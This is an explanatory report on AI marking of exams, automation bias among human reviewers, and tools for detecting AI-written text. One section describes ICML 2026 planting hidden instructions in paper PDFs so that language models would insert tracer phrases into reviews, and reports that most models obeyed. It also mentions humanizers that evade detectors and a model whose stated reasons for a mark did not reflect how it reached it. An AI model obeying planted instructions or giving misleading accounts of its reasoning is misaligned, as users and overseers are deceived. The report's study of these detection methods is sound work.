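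Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark it. The researchers gave no training examples and set the models to do as little reasoning as possible. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two sets of marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring the gaps between marks makes one four-mark gap count as much as sixteen one-mark gaps. The table compares the best model in each subject with the two examiners. The last column is a further calculation, explained below.

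| Subject | Best model | Model and examiners | Two examiners | Marker with no random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other simply by being more consistent, because the gap between two examiners' marks includes random error from both. If each examiner's mark is the right mark plus independent random error, and the kappa between two examiners is R, a marker that always gave the right mark would have a kappa of 2R/(1 + R) with either of them. The best models' kappas with examiners fall between R and this value.

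Many of the models performed similarly, and cheap ones often did about as well as expensive ones. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, which is negligible next to the cost of an examiner's time.

The evidence for using AI as a second marker on GCSE-style questions is strong despite some limitations, and it covers questions from one-word answers to 40-mark creative writing. All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. The English result comes from 899 answers to only eight questions, and in maths the AI's advantage over the examiners could be close to zero. Picking the best of several models in each subject also slightly inflates the result.

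### Marks that bunch in the middle

AI marking has produced worse results on university essays. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had already marked each essay against seven criteria. The researchers tried four ways of prompting each model, including some that supplied human marks and feedback as a guide.

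The AI's average mark ranged from about 4 marks below the human average of 66 to 7 above it, depending on the model and prompt. Its overall marks for individual essays differed more, from 24 marks below the academic's to 21 above.

The widest gap was 40 marks out of 100 for one criterion, organisation. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported it as if it applied to a whole essay. It was the largest gap among 2,800 criterion marks (50 essays, seven criteria and eight combinations of model and prompt), so it shows the worst error rather than the typical one.

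A more general problem was that the AI gave nearly everything a middling mark. Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts an AI mark of about 66 for an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 for one with a human mark of 80. Averaging the human and AI marks would therefore shrink the difference between these essays from 30 marks to about 15.

Some of this bunching would happen with a second human marker too. An essay with an unusually high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second mark tends to be lower. If two academics agreed about as well as the GCSE English examiners, a 30-mark difference would shrink to about 20 with the second academic, whereas it shrank to 1 with the AI.

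Kay and colleagues' paper appeared two months after the GCSE paper but tested older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. OpRaise used newer ones on 761 psychology essays, a figure that comes from the University of Cambridge. It combined the marks of all three models, and its results help to separate the effect of the model from that of the task:

| | GCSE answers | Bioscience essays | Psychology essays |
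|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Human marks used for comparison | Two examiners per answer | One academic per essay | Marks from routine university exams |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.86 for the best models | Overall marks 24 below to 21 above | Kappa of 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33 at the three universities |

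The newer models still bunched marks in the middle. The spread of their marks was 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. The AI and the human markers put an essay in the same degree class 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

The task probably explains more of the difference. A GCSE mark scheme often specifies what earns each mark, while a university rubric may separate essays with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Kay and colleagues suspect that such words are hard for AI to apply. The kappas are not directly comparable, however, because Fox and colleagues chose answers from across the whole range of attainment. This raises kappa, since the same errors are smaller relative to the wider differences between students. At Cambridge, the AI agreed with human markers about as well as OpRaise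 would expect two human markers to agree.

AI can also give lower marks than instructors do. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026), ChatGPT gave 57 laboratory reports an average of 7.9, compared with the instructors' 8.6, and ranked the reports quite differently. A university therefore cannot correct AI marking by subtracting a few marks from every student.

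Bunching also weakens AI as a check on human marks. Suppose an essay deserves 80 and the AI gives it 67. If the examiner correctly gives it 80, a senior examiner has to review a correct mark. If the examiner gives it 66, the error goes unreviewed because the two marks nearly match. The check is least useful for the strongest and weakest students, who may be close to a first or a fail.

### Why agreement is not enough

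Even near-perfect agreement with examiners would not show that AI marks are valid, meaning they measure what the exam is supposed to measure. An AI could match examiners' marks for the wrong reasons. If better students write longer essays, for example, a program that only counted words would agree with examiners fairly often. But it would also reward padding and penalise a student who made the same argument in fewer words.

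OpRaise found some signs of this. The AI gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, but these features were almost unrelated to the human marks. The effects were mostly small, but students could learn to exploit them.

Williamson lists four things an AI marker might do: predict human marks, complement them, replicate human marking with all its flaws, or improve on it. Agreement with human marks is evidence only that the AI predicts them. An exam body needs other evidence to show that the AI measures the same qualities as an examiner. It could alter something irrelevant in an answer, such as its length or style, and check whether the mark changes. It could also compare students' AI marks with their results on related papers.

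Asking the AI to explain its marks is of limited help in checking them. Williamson cites research on GPT-4 which found that the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a rating. A teacher who approves a mark because the explanation is convincing has therefore not checked the marking itself.

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. When an AI disagrees with a single academic, the academic may be wrong, and Kay and colleagues suggest using the consensus of several markers instead. Even a consensus contains any bias the markers share. An AI that reproduced this bias would score better on agreement than one that avoided it.

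AIs can share the same faults, so agreement between them is no better evidence. OpRaise's three models agreed more closely with one another than with people, and combining their marks did not stop the bunching.

High average agreement can also hide unfairness to a small group. If an AI marks 5% of students four marks too low and everyone else correctly, its average error is only 0.2 marks. Williamson cites a study in which the gap between GPT-4o's marks and human marks varied with the writer's predicted race or ethnicity. The researchers could not tell which features of the essays caused this variation. An exam body therefore has to compare AI and human marks separately for each group, which requires enough human marks from each one.

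Agreement may also fall once students know that AI will mark their work, because they may start writing for the program. Nearly all the evidence comes from answers that students wrote for human readers. To detect a fall, an exam body would need examiners to mark a fresh sample blind every year.

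## Why human reviewers approve wrong AI output

The marking example assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's wrong marks. This catch rate, f in the net-saving formula, largely determines the value of a review, but few employers or exam bodies know theirs. It can be low even among trained staff, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

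### How a reviewer comes to agree

An AI's score can anchor the recruiter or examiner who reviews it. Suppose a recruiter watches a recorded interview that software has scored at 82 out of 100. A confident answer seems to support the score, and the recruiter may excuse a vague one as a good candidate's lapse. If the score had been 45, the same vague answer might have seemed to confirm that the candidate was weak.

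The recruiter also knows that the score is usually right. If 2% of scores are badly wrong, someone who approves everything is right 49 times out of 50. Attention fades when faults are this rare, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A better AI can make the problem worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was of higher quality.

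Reviewers may also have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Real reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" too, according to Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

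Rejecting an AI's output takes more work than approving it. In the marking example, an examiner who approves a mark spends 12 minutes on the script, while one who rejects it spends 32, including the re-marking. If the exam body counts scripts per day, every error an examiner finds makes them look slower. Gaube and colleagues list such productivity targets among the things that undermine oversight.

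Sometimes a reviewer can check AI output only against other AI output. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI had often written the job requirements, the interview scoring guide or the summary of what the candidate said. A recruiter who compares an AI's score with an AI's summary may find that the two agree, yet learn nothing about the interview.

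### Duolingo's false alarms

The clearest measurement comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use for admissions. Software flags typing that looks like copying, and a human proctor watches the video and decides whether the person cheated. Duolingo added false flags to old sessions in which nobody had cheated and mixed those sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors did not know about the experiment, and it could not affect the test takers.

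Proctors accepted 50% of the AI's false flags yet scored above 90% on Duolingo's routine accuracy checks, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software company's summary of a Duolingo talk. Both figures can be true if most flags are correct. For example, if 90 of every 100 flags are right, and a proctor upholds all of those and half of the other ten, the proctor is right 95% of the time but misses half of the AI's errors.

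Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines to tell proctors that a flag was only a preliminary alert, that they made the final decision, and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. It did not change the detection model or the screen the proctors used. After the rewrite, proctors rejected 71% of the false flags.

The model wrongly flags about 1% of honest work. If that means it flags 100 of every 10,000 honest test-takers, and proctors treat those flags like the planted ones, they would wrongly uphold 50 under the old guidelines and 29 under the new ones. The model's false flags may be harder to reject than planted ones, because something unusual in the typing must have triggered them.

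ZenML does not give the number of proctors or sessions. The improvement could be due to chance if each round had 30 false flags, but almost certainly not if each had 100. ZenML also does not report how often proctors rejected correct flags. Proctors who became more willing to reject any flag would reject more false ones, but they would also miss more cheating. To rule this out, Duolingo would have to give proctors known cases of cheating as well.

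Wrong approvals can also make the software less accurate if a company logs each upheld flag as a confirmed case and trains the model on it, because the model learns to repeat the errors. Duolingo found a related problem when it asked proctors whether the software had detected headphones. Proctors answered "no" to protect a person with a hearing aid, and the model received that answer as feedback that it had misread the picture. The company now asks separately what the model detected and whether the person broke a rule.

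### Equally good candidates and a biased AI

In hiring, the AI's mistake may be a preference that no single decision reveals. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the US screen CVs for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers had tested these four CVs to make sure they were about equally strong. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

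Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three they saw simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias copied the average preferences of three real language models, or reversed them. For jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 a year, the results were:

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People chose more White candidates |
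|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices showed almost exactly the same bias. When it was completely biased, they corrected only part of the bias, about as much as if they had ignored the AI in one round out of five and followed it in the rest. For low-paid jobs, the correction was equivalent to ignoring the AI in between a quarter and a third of rounds.

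Participants who followed the AI were not necessarily careless, because the four candidates were equally good and a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. The experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. But a tie-breaker that always favours the same group excludes the other. Each participant saw only one moderately biased shortlist, so none could have noticed a pattern that appears only across many shortlists.

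Distrust of the AI protected people inconsistently. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, a complete bias that fitted common stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, but a complete bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) concludes that even people who recognise the bias do not fully resist it.

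Most participants had little or no hiring experience, though those with more experience did not do detectably better. The researchers dropped the 15% of rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, so these results come from rounds in which participants were more attentive.

### Recruiters who also searched for themselves

Professional recruiters in Denmark did more to correct an AI's imbalance. At Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has suggested 100 candidates before they search, but they can ignore the suggestions. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

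The ratio for each list is the share of available women who were on it divided by the share of available men who were on it. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being listed, and 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
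| The same recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
| Their choices from both sources combined | 0.85 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71. Recruiters raised this to 0.79 by choosing among the suggestions, which corrected only a little over a quarter of the imbalance. Their own searches then brought in proportionately more women.

Closer reading seems to have helped. Among the AI's suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.65 for candidates whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.74 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse list, consciously or not. But the search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters may instead have found qualified women whom the AI had ranked too low.

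The recruiters decided when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The combined ratio of 0.85 may therefore be higher than 0.81 partly because the vacancies were different. The ratio also compares each list with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so 1 is not always the right target.

The American participants could only choose among five CVs, while the Danish recruiters could look for candidates the AI had not suggested. That may be why the Danish recruiters corrected more, although the two studies also differ in the kind of bias, the country and the reviewers' experience.

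### When a human check gives false assurance

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, requiring oversight may do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, since a person appears to be responsible for every decision. That person may then take the blame for the vendor's or the agency's mistakes. Green proposes that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

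Duolingo's experience supports this argument. Before the experiment, the company could have cited trained proctors with accuracy scores above 90% as its safeguard against false accusations. The researchers who ran the CV experiment likewise say in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

Evidence from other fields also gives little reason to assume that human review works. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI, and their results varied widely.

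Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails under bad conditions, which an organisation can change. Faas and colleagues summarise four requirements from earlier research: reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues add practical conditions, such as getting the relevant information in time and having a way to intervene that is not too slow or costly.

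The two positions are compatible, because Green objects to assuming that these conditions hold and his critics list them. It is less clear whether an employer can meet the conditions and still save time. A recruiter who has the full recording, an hour to study it and no daily target will catch more errors, but will also take longer than one who conducts the interview.

Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring example, which illustrates their framework but does not test it. Software transcribes recorded interviews and gives each applicant a score for fit. Poor sound can garble the transcript and lower the score, especially for people whose first language is not English. Three kinds of staff watch for this:

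| Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Scores over time and across groups | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance officer | Whether a reported problem is unfair | Stop the software and propose a remedy |

The technician could notice a moderate bias like the one in the CV experiment, but a manager who sees one applicant at a time would probably miss it. The manager also has to fill the job quickly, which is a reason not to check too closely. The warning tool helps only with bad transcripts, and a perfect transcript can still get the wrong score. Two people with overlapping duties might also each leave a problem to the other.

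### What the remedies cost

Marking each script before seeing the AI's mark prevents anchoring but uses up the time the AI saves. A quicker option is to read the script and write down a rough grade before the AI's mark appears. If this adds a minute to a 12-minute review, the exam body saves 4.8 minutes per script instead of 5.8, less the time for any extra corrections. Jisc's dual marking uses the same order to avoid steering the marker. However, the Danish recruiters saw the AI's list first and still produced more balanced lists from their own searches, so doing some independent work may matter more than doing it first.

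Requiring independent evidence has the best support, because Duolingo measured the effect. ZenML does not report how much longer proctors then took. If a similar rule raised examiners' catch rate from 50% to 71%, a review could lengthen from 12 minutes to about 17 before each corrected mark took more staff time than before. At 17 minutes, the exam body would save only about half a minute per script. The evidence has to come from the script or recording itself, not from an AI's summary of it. Colorado's rule that reviewers consider the primary evidence has the same purpose.

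Rotating reviewers between tasks should help with fading attention, but none of these studies measured whether it changes the share of errors reviewers catch. Rotation also adds time. If an examiner changes tasks every hour and loses three minutes settling in each time, a 12-minute review effectively takes 12.6 minutes.

Examiners could also alternate between reviewing and ordinary marking to keep their skills in use. Surati and colleagues found signs of lost skill among recruiters who used AI, especially junior ones. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced doctors. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors' detection rate for bowel growths in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If examiners marked one script in ten without seeing the AI's mark, the average time saved would drop from 5.8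 minutes to 5.1, but the exam body would also learn how often the AI was wrong.

Bias training takes little time, but its effect is less certain. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a five-minute test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they screened CVs. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

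### Seeding errors to measure the catch rate

A seeded error is a known false output that an organisation places among real ones to test whether reviewers catch it. Duolingo's false flags were seeded errors. An exam body could do the same by adding old scripts with wrong AI marks, as long as it removed them before issuing results.

Reviewing 100 seeded scripts at 12 minutes each takes 20 hours. This adds 10% to the reviewing time for 1,000 real scripts, but only 1% for 10,000. Examiners don't have to re-mark the seeded scripts they reject, because the software can show them the correct mark immediately.

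If examiners catch 60 of the 100 errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is accurate enough to judge the review process. An examiner who catches six out of ten could have a true rate from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide a range to judge that examiner.

The errors planted to test examiners have to resemble the AI's real ones. Obviously absurd marks would make the review look better than it is. It is better to use mistakes that examiners have already found by marking scripts blind. The exam body should also track how often examiners reject correct marks, since an examiner who rejected every mark would catch every error.

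Planting known errors among the AI's marks may also keep reviewers alert. If 2% of 1,000 AI marks are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong marks that reviewers see from one in 50 to about one in nine. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted gives them another reason to check carefully.

### What a measured catch rate changes

The next table varies only the catch rate in the earlier marking example, where the AI gets 10% of marks wrong and an examiner spends 12 minutes reviewing each script.

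| Catch rate | Minutes saved per script | Marks still wrong | Staff minutes per corrected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2 | 1% | 153 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 4% | 220 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 7% | 420 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 9% | 1,220 |

When examiners miss more errors, they correct fewer marks, so the exam body saves more time. A manager who tracks only hours would therefore see a decline in checking as an efficiency gain.

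A low catch rate can also make review a poor use of examiners' time. If examiners catch 50% of wrong marks, reviewing 1,000 scripts takes 217 hours, including corrections, and fixes 50 marks. In the same time, they could mark 650 of those scripts from scratch and, if their own marks were right, fix 65 wrong marks.

In this example, review corrects more marks per hour than fresh marking only if the catch rate is above two-thirds. The threshold is lower if examiners make mistakes when marking afresh or if reviews are quicker. Marking 650 scripts afresh would leave the other 350 with only an AI mark, which Ofqual does not allow. But an exam body that knows its catch rate is 50% can at least stop assuming that every reviewed mark has been properly checked, and spend some of the reviewing time on the remedies above.

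## Detecting AI-written text

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay often has only the text to go on, and people are poor at telling AI writing from human writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) gave five admissions officers at an American university 100 application essays, half of them AI-written according to a commercial detector. The published figures imply that the officers recognised about 71% of the AI essays but also judged a third of the human ones to be probably AI-written. Good detection software mislabels human writing far less often.

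### Trained classifiers and predictable wording

Most detectors are classifiers, programs trained on texts by people and by AI to tell the two apart. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes classifiers that use features researchers have chosen, such as vocabulary, and neural networks that learn from the raw text. The neural networks are usually slightly more accurate, but their results are hard to explain to a student, and they may do much worse on essays that answer a new question or come from a new AI model.

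Many detectors also measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each word a probability p, based on the words before it. The perplexity of a text is

exp(−average of ln p)

If a language model gave every word in a text a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the text's perplexity would be 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually generate likely words. Some tools also measure burstiness, or how much predictability varies across the text.

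People write predictably too, especially in a formal style. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Four tools that rely on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI-written. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none. The tests used each tool's standard settings, and other settings might have given better results.

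Detectors also become outdated. Hao trained detectors on essays from one OpenAI model at a time and tested them on essays from others. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and similar models generally did poorly on GPT-5, but a detector trained on essays from all the models did well on each. A school that buys a detector should ask when the vendor last retrained it.

### Watermarks

An AI company can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone writing without the key would use words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. The chance that at least 132 of their 200 words would come from that half is less than one in 200,000. For at least 33 of 50 words, the same proportion, the chance is about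 one in 60, so a watermark is much weaker evidence in a short text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a way to mark a model's text without favouring particular words. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a key and the preceding words determine the pick, and anyone who has the key can check whether the words fit the pattern. Facts and computer code leave fewer such choices, so they carry less of the watermark.

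The EU's AI Act is making watermarks common by requiring companies to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Anthropic is adding its watermark worldwide. OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT text in the EU and to let software developers opt in, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. A school in London, which is outside the EU, therefore can't assume that an essay from ChatGPT has a watermark. Each company has its own key, so the school would need a separate check for each one. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

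OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) when the company sets it to flag 1% of other text by mistake. If a quarter of the words are changed, it catches 17%. Failing to find a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught undisclosed AI use in peer reviews without analysing anyone's writing style. Researchers who submit papers to the conference often have to review other people's in return, and some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers added text that human readers couldn't see to every paper's PDF, instructing any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs.

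*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers wrote 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't merely pointing out the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. Some of those papers presumably had co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

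The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all these reviews at one in 10,000. By comparison, a text detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 400 of the roughly 80,000 reviews the conference received, if people wrote nearly all of them.

The error rate can be this low because it depends on the organisers' random choice of phrase, not on how people write. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, points out that a phrase may be rare in general but a habit of one reviewer. A detector that relied on such phrases would repeatedly accuse that person. The list of possible phrases must also be long. One early version of the method chose from 1,200 opening phrases, so chance alone could produce up to eight matches in 10,000 human reviews.

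In tests before the deadline, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues found that over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another AI reworded them. But the method mainly catches people who give the whole file to an AI and paste in its answer, and it was publicly known for most of the review period, so the true share of rule-breakers was probably higher than the share it caught.

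Hidden instructions can also harm innocent people. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a reviewer for another conference, NeurIPS, noticed an instruction that the conference had hidden in a paper. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support".

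A teacher could hide an instruction in an assignment sheet in the same way. But a blind student's screen reader might read the hidden text aloud, and the student might follow it in good faith. The teacher would need to ask how the phrase got into the essay before accusing anyone.

### Capping the false-positive rate

Most schools and employers will use commercial text detectors, because they work on any document. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of these (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older free tool, RoBERTa. The study used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news articles, novels, CVs and reviews. Four AI models each wrote a version of every passage.

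A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector produces fewer false flags but misses more AI text. The same score can mean different things on different tools, so comparing tools at a shared threshold, such as 0.9, is not very informative.

Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, which is the highest false-positive rate an institution will accept, such as 0.5%. The institution adjusts each tool's threshold until the tool wrongly flags no more than that share of human-written texts. It then compares how much AI-written text each tool misses.

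Pangram was the only tool that met a 0.5% cap on false positives while catching nearly all the AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did much better under a 1% cap than under the strictest, and RoBERTa missed most AI text under every cap. The researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, so an institution will probably get somewhat worse results on its own documents.

Very short texts are harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words, depending on the type of text. Employers should therefore be careful about running it on two-sentence answers from an application form.

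The researchers also put the AI texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the AI texts in most categories. Originality.ai missed around 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. These results are from 2025, and both detectors and humanizers have changed since.

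### Tests of the mid-2026 tools

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial tools on passages of about 500 words. The human passages predated ChatGPT and came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models wrote the AI passages, either from a short, plain instruction or by imitating one of these writers.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
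|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed, out of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

A student who asks a chatbot for an essay and hands in the result is therefore very likely to be flagged. Imitations escaped detection most often in scientific writing, where the tools missed 24% to 29% of the passages, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

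The tools falsely flagged none of the 495 passages, but their true false-positive rates could still be above zero. If a tool's true rate were 0.6%, the chance of seeing no false flags would be 0.994⁴⁹⁵, or about 5%. The test can therefore rule out rates well above 0.6%, but it can't show that a tool meets a 0.5% cap. Even the 0.6% limit may be too low, because each author supplied five passages. If a detector treats all of an author's passages alike, the test is closer to one with 99 passages, and the limit rises to about 3%.

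Isley and colleagues provide better evidence on ordinary writers. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on three years of real application essays written before ChatGPT was in use. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Applicants submitted about five essays each, so the rates per essay were lower. But the applicants were adults applying for a master's degree, and a tool could make more mistakes with the work of 15-year-olds.

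### How many flags are right

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a tool that misses 10% of AI-written work. The table applies the earlier base-rate calculation to false-positive rates of 0.5% (the cap that Pangram met) and 3.8% (Originality.ai's rate in Epoch AI's test).

| Essays involving misuse | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
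| 10% | 0.5% | 90 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9 | 4.95 | 65% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 90 | 34.2 | 72% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 9 | 37.6 | 19% |

In the last row, a teacher who treated every flag as proof would punish about four honest students for each guilty one.

A watermark check has the same problem. If 10% of essays are AI-written and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, about 90% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If every student who cheats changes enough words to lower the catch rate to 17%, that share falls to 65%.

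The school doesn't know how common misuse is, but it can estimate this from the number of flags. If F is the share of essays that the tool flags, the base rate is

b = (F − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and flags 50 of 1,000 essays, the share written by AI (b) is about 5%, and roughly nine in ten flags are correct. If it flags only six, about five of those are probably false. These estimates are accurate only if the error rates are accurate too, and the rates may differ for the school's own students.

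In some places misuse is so common that false flags are a small share of all flags. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI in application essays, yet GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025.

Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing could get several flags while most others get none. A second flag on the same student is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than it seems.

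### What a correct flag can't show

A detector can correctly flag AI use by a student who followed the rules, because the rules may allow AI for correcting grammar but not for drafting. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compares a student who has AI polish their own work with one who has it write the entire draft, and finds that commercial detectors often flag both.

Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects a few commas, there is too little of the watermark to detect, but a translation carries it in full because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it would hand in watermarked text, even though the argument and evidence are their own. Whether that is misuse depends on whether the essay is meant to test English or history.

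Conversely, a student may get the whole argument from a chatbot and write it up in their own words. A detector would probably pass the essay, and would be right that the student wrote the sentences. But a teacher can't learn from either a pass or a flag whether the student can construct an argument.

ICML avoided part of this problem by having two sets of rules. One banned reviewers from using AI at all, and the other let them use it to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers took action only against reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Any AI use by them was a violation, so nobody had to work out how much the AI had contributed. A school could ban AI for a particular assignment in the same way, but the ban would also cover uses it might otherwise welcome.

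### Old findings about non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, so using AI made them look more human. The paper cautions that the finding may not apply to current systems.

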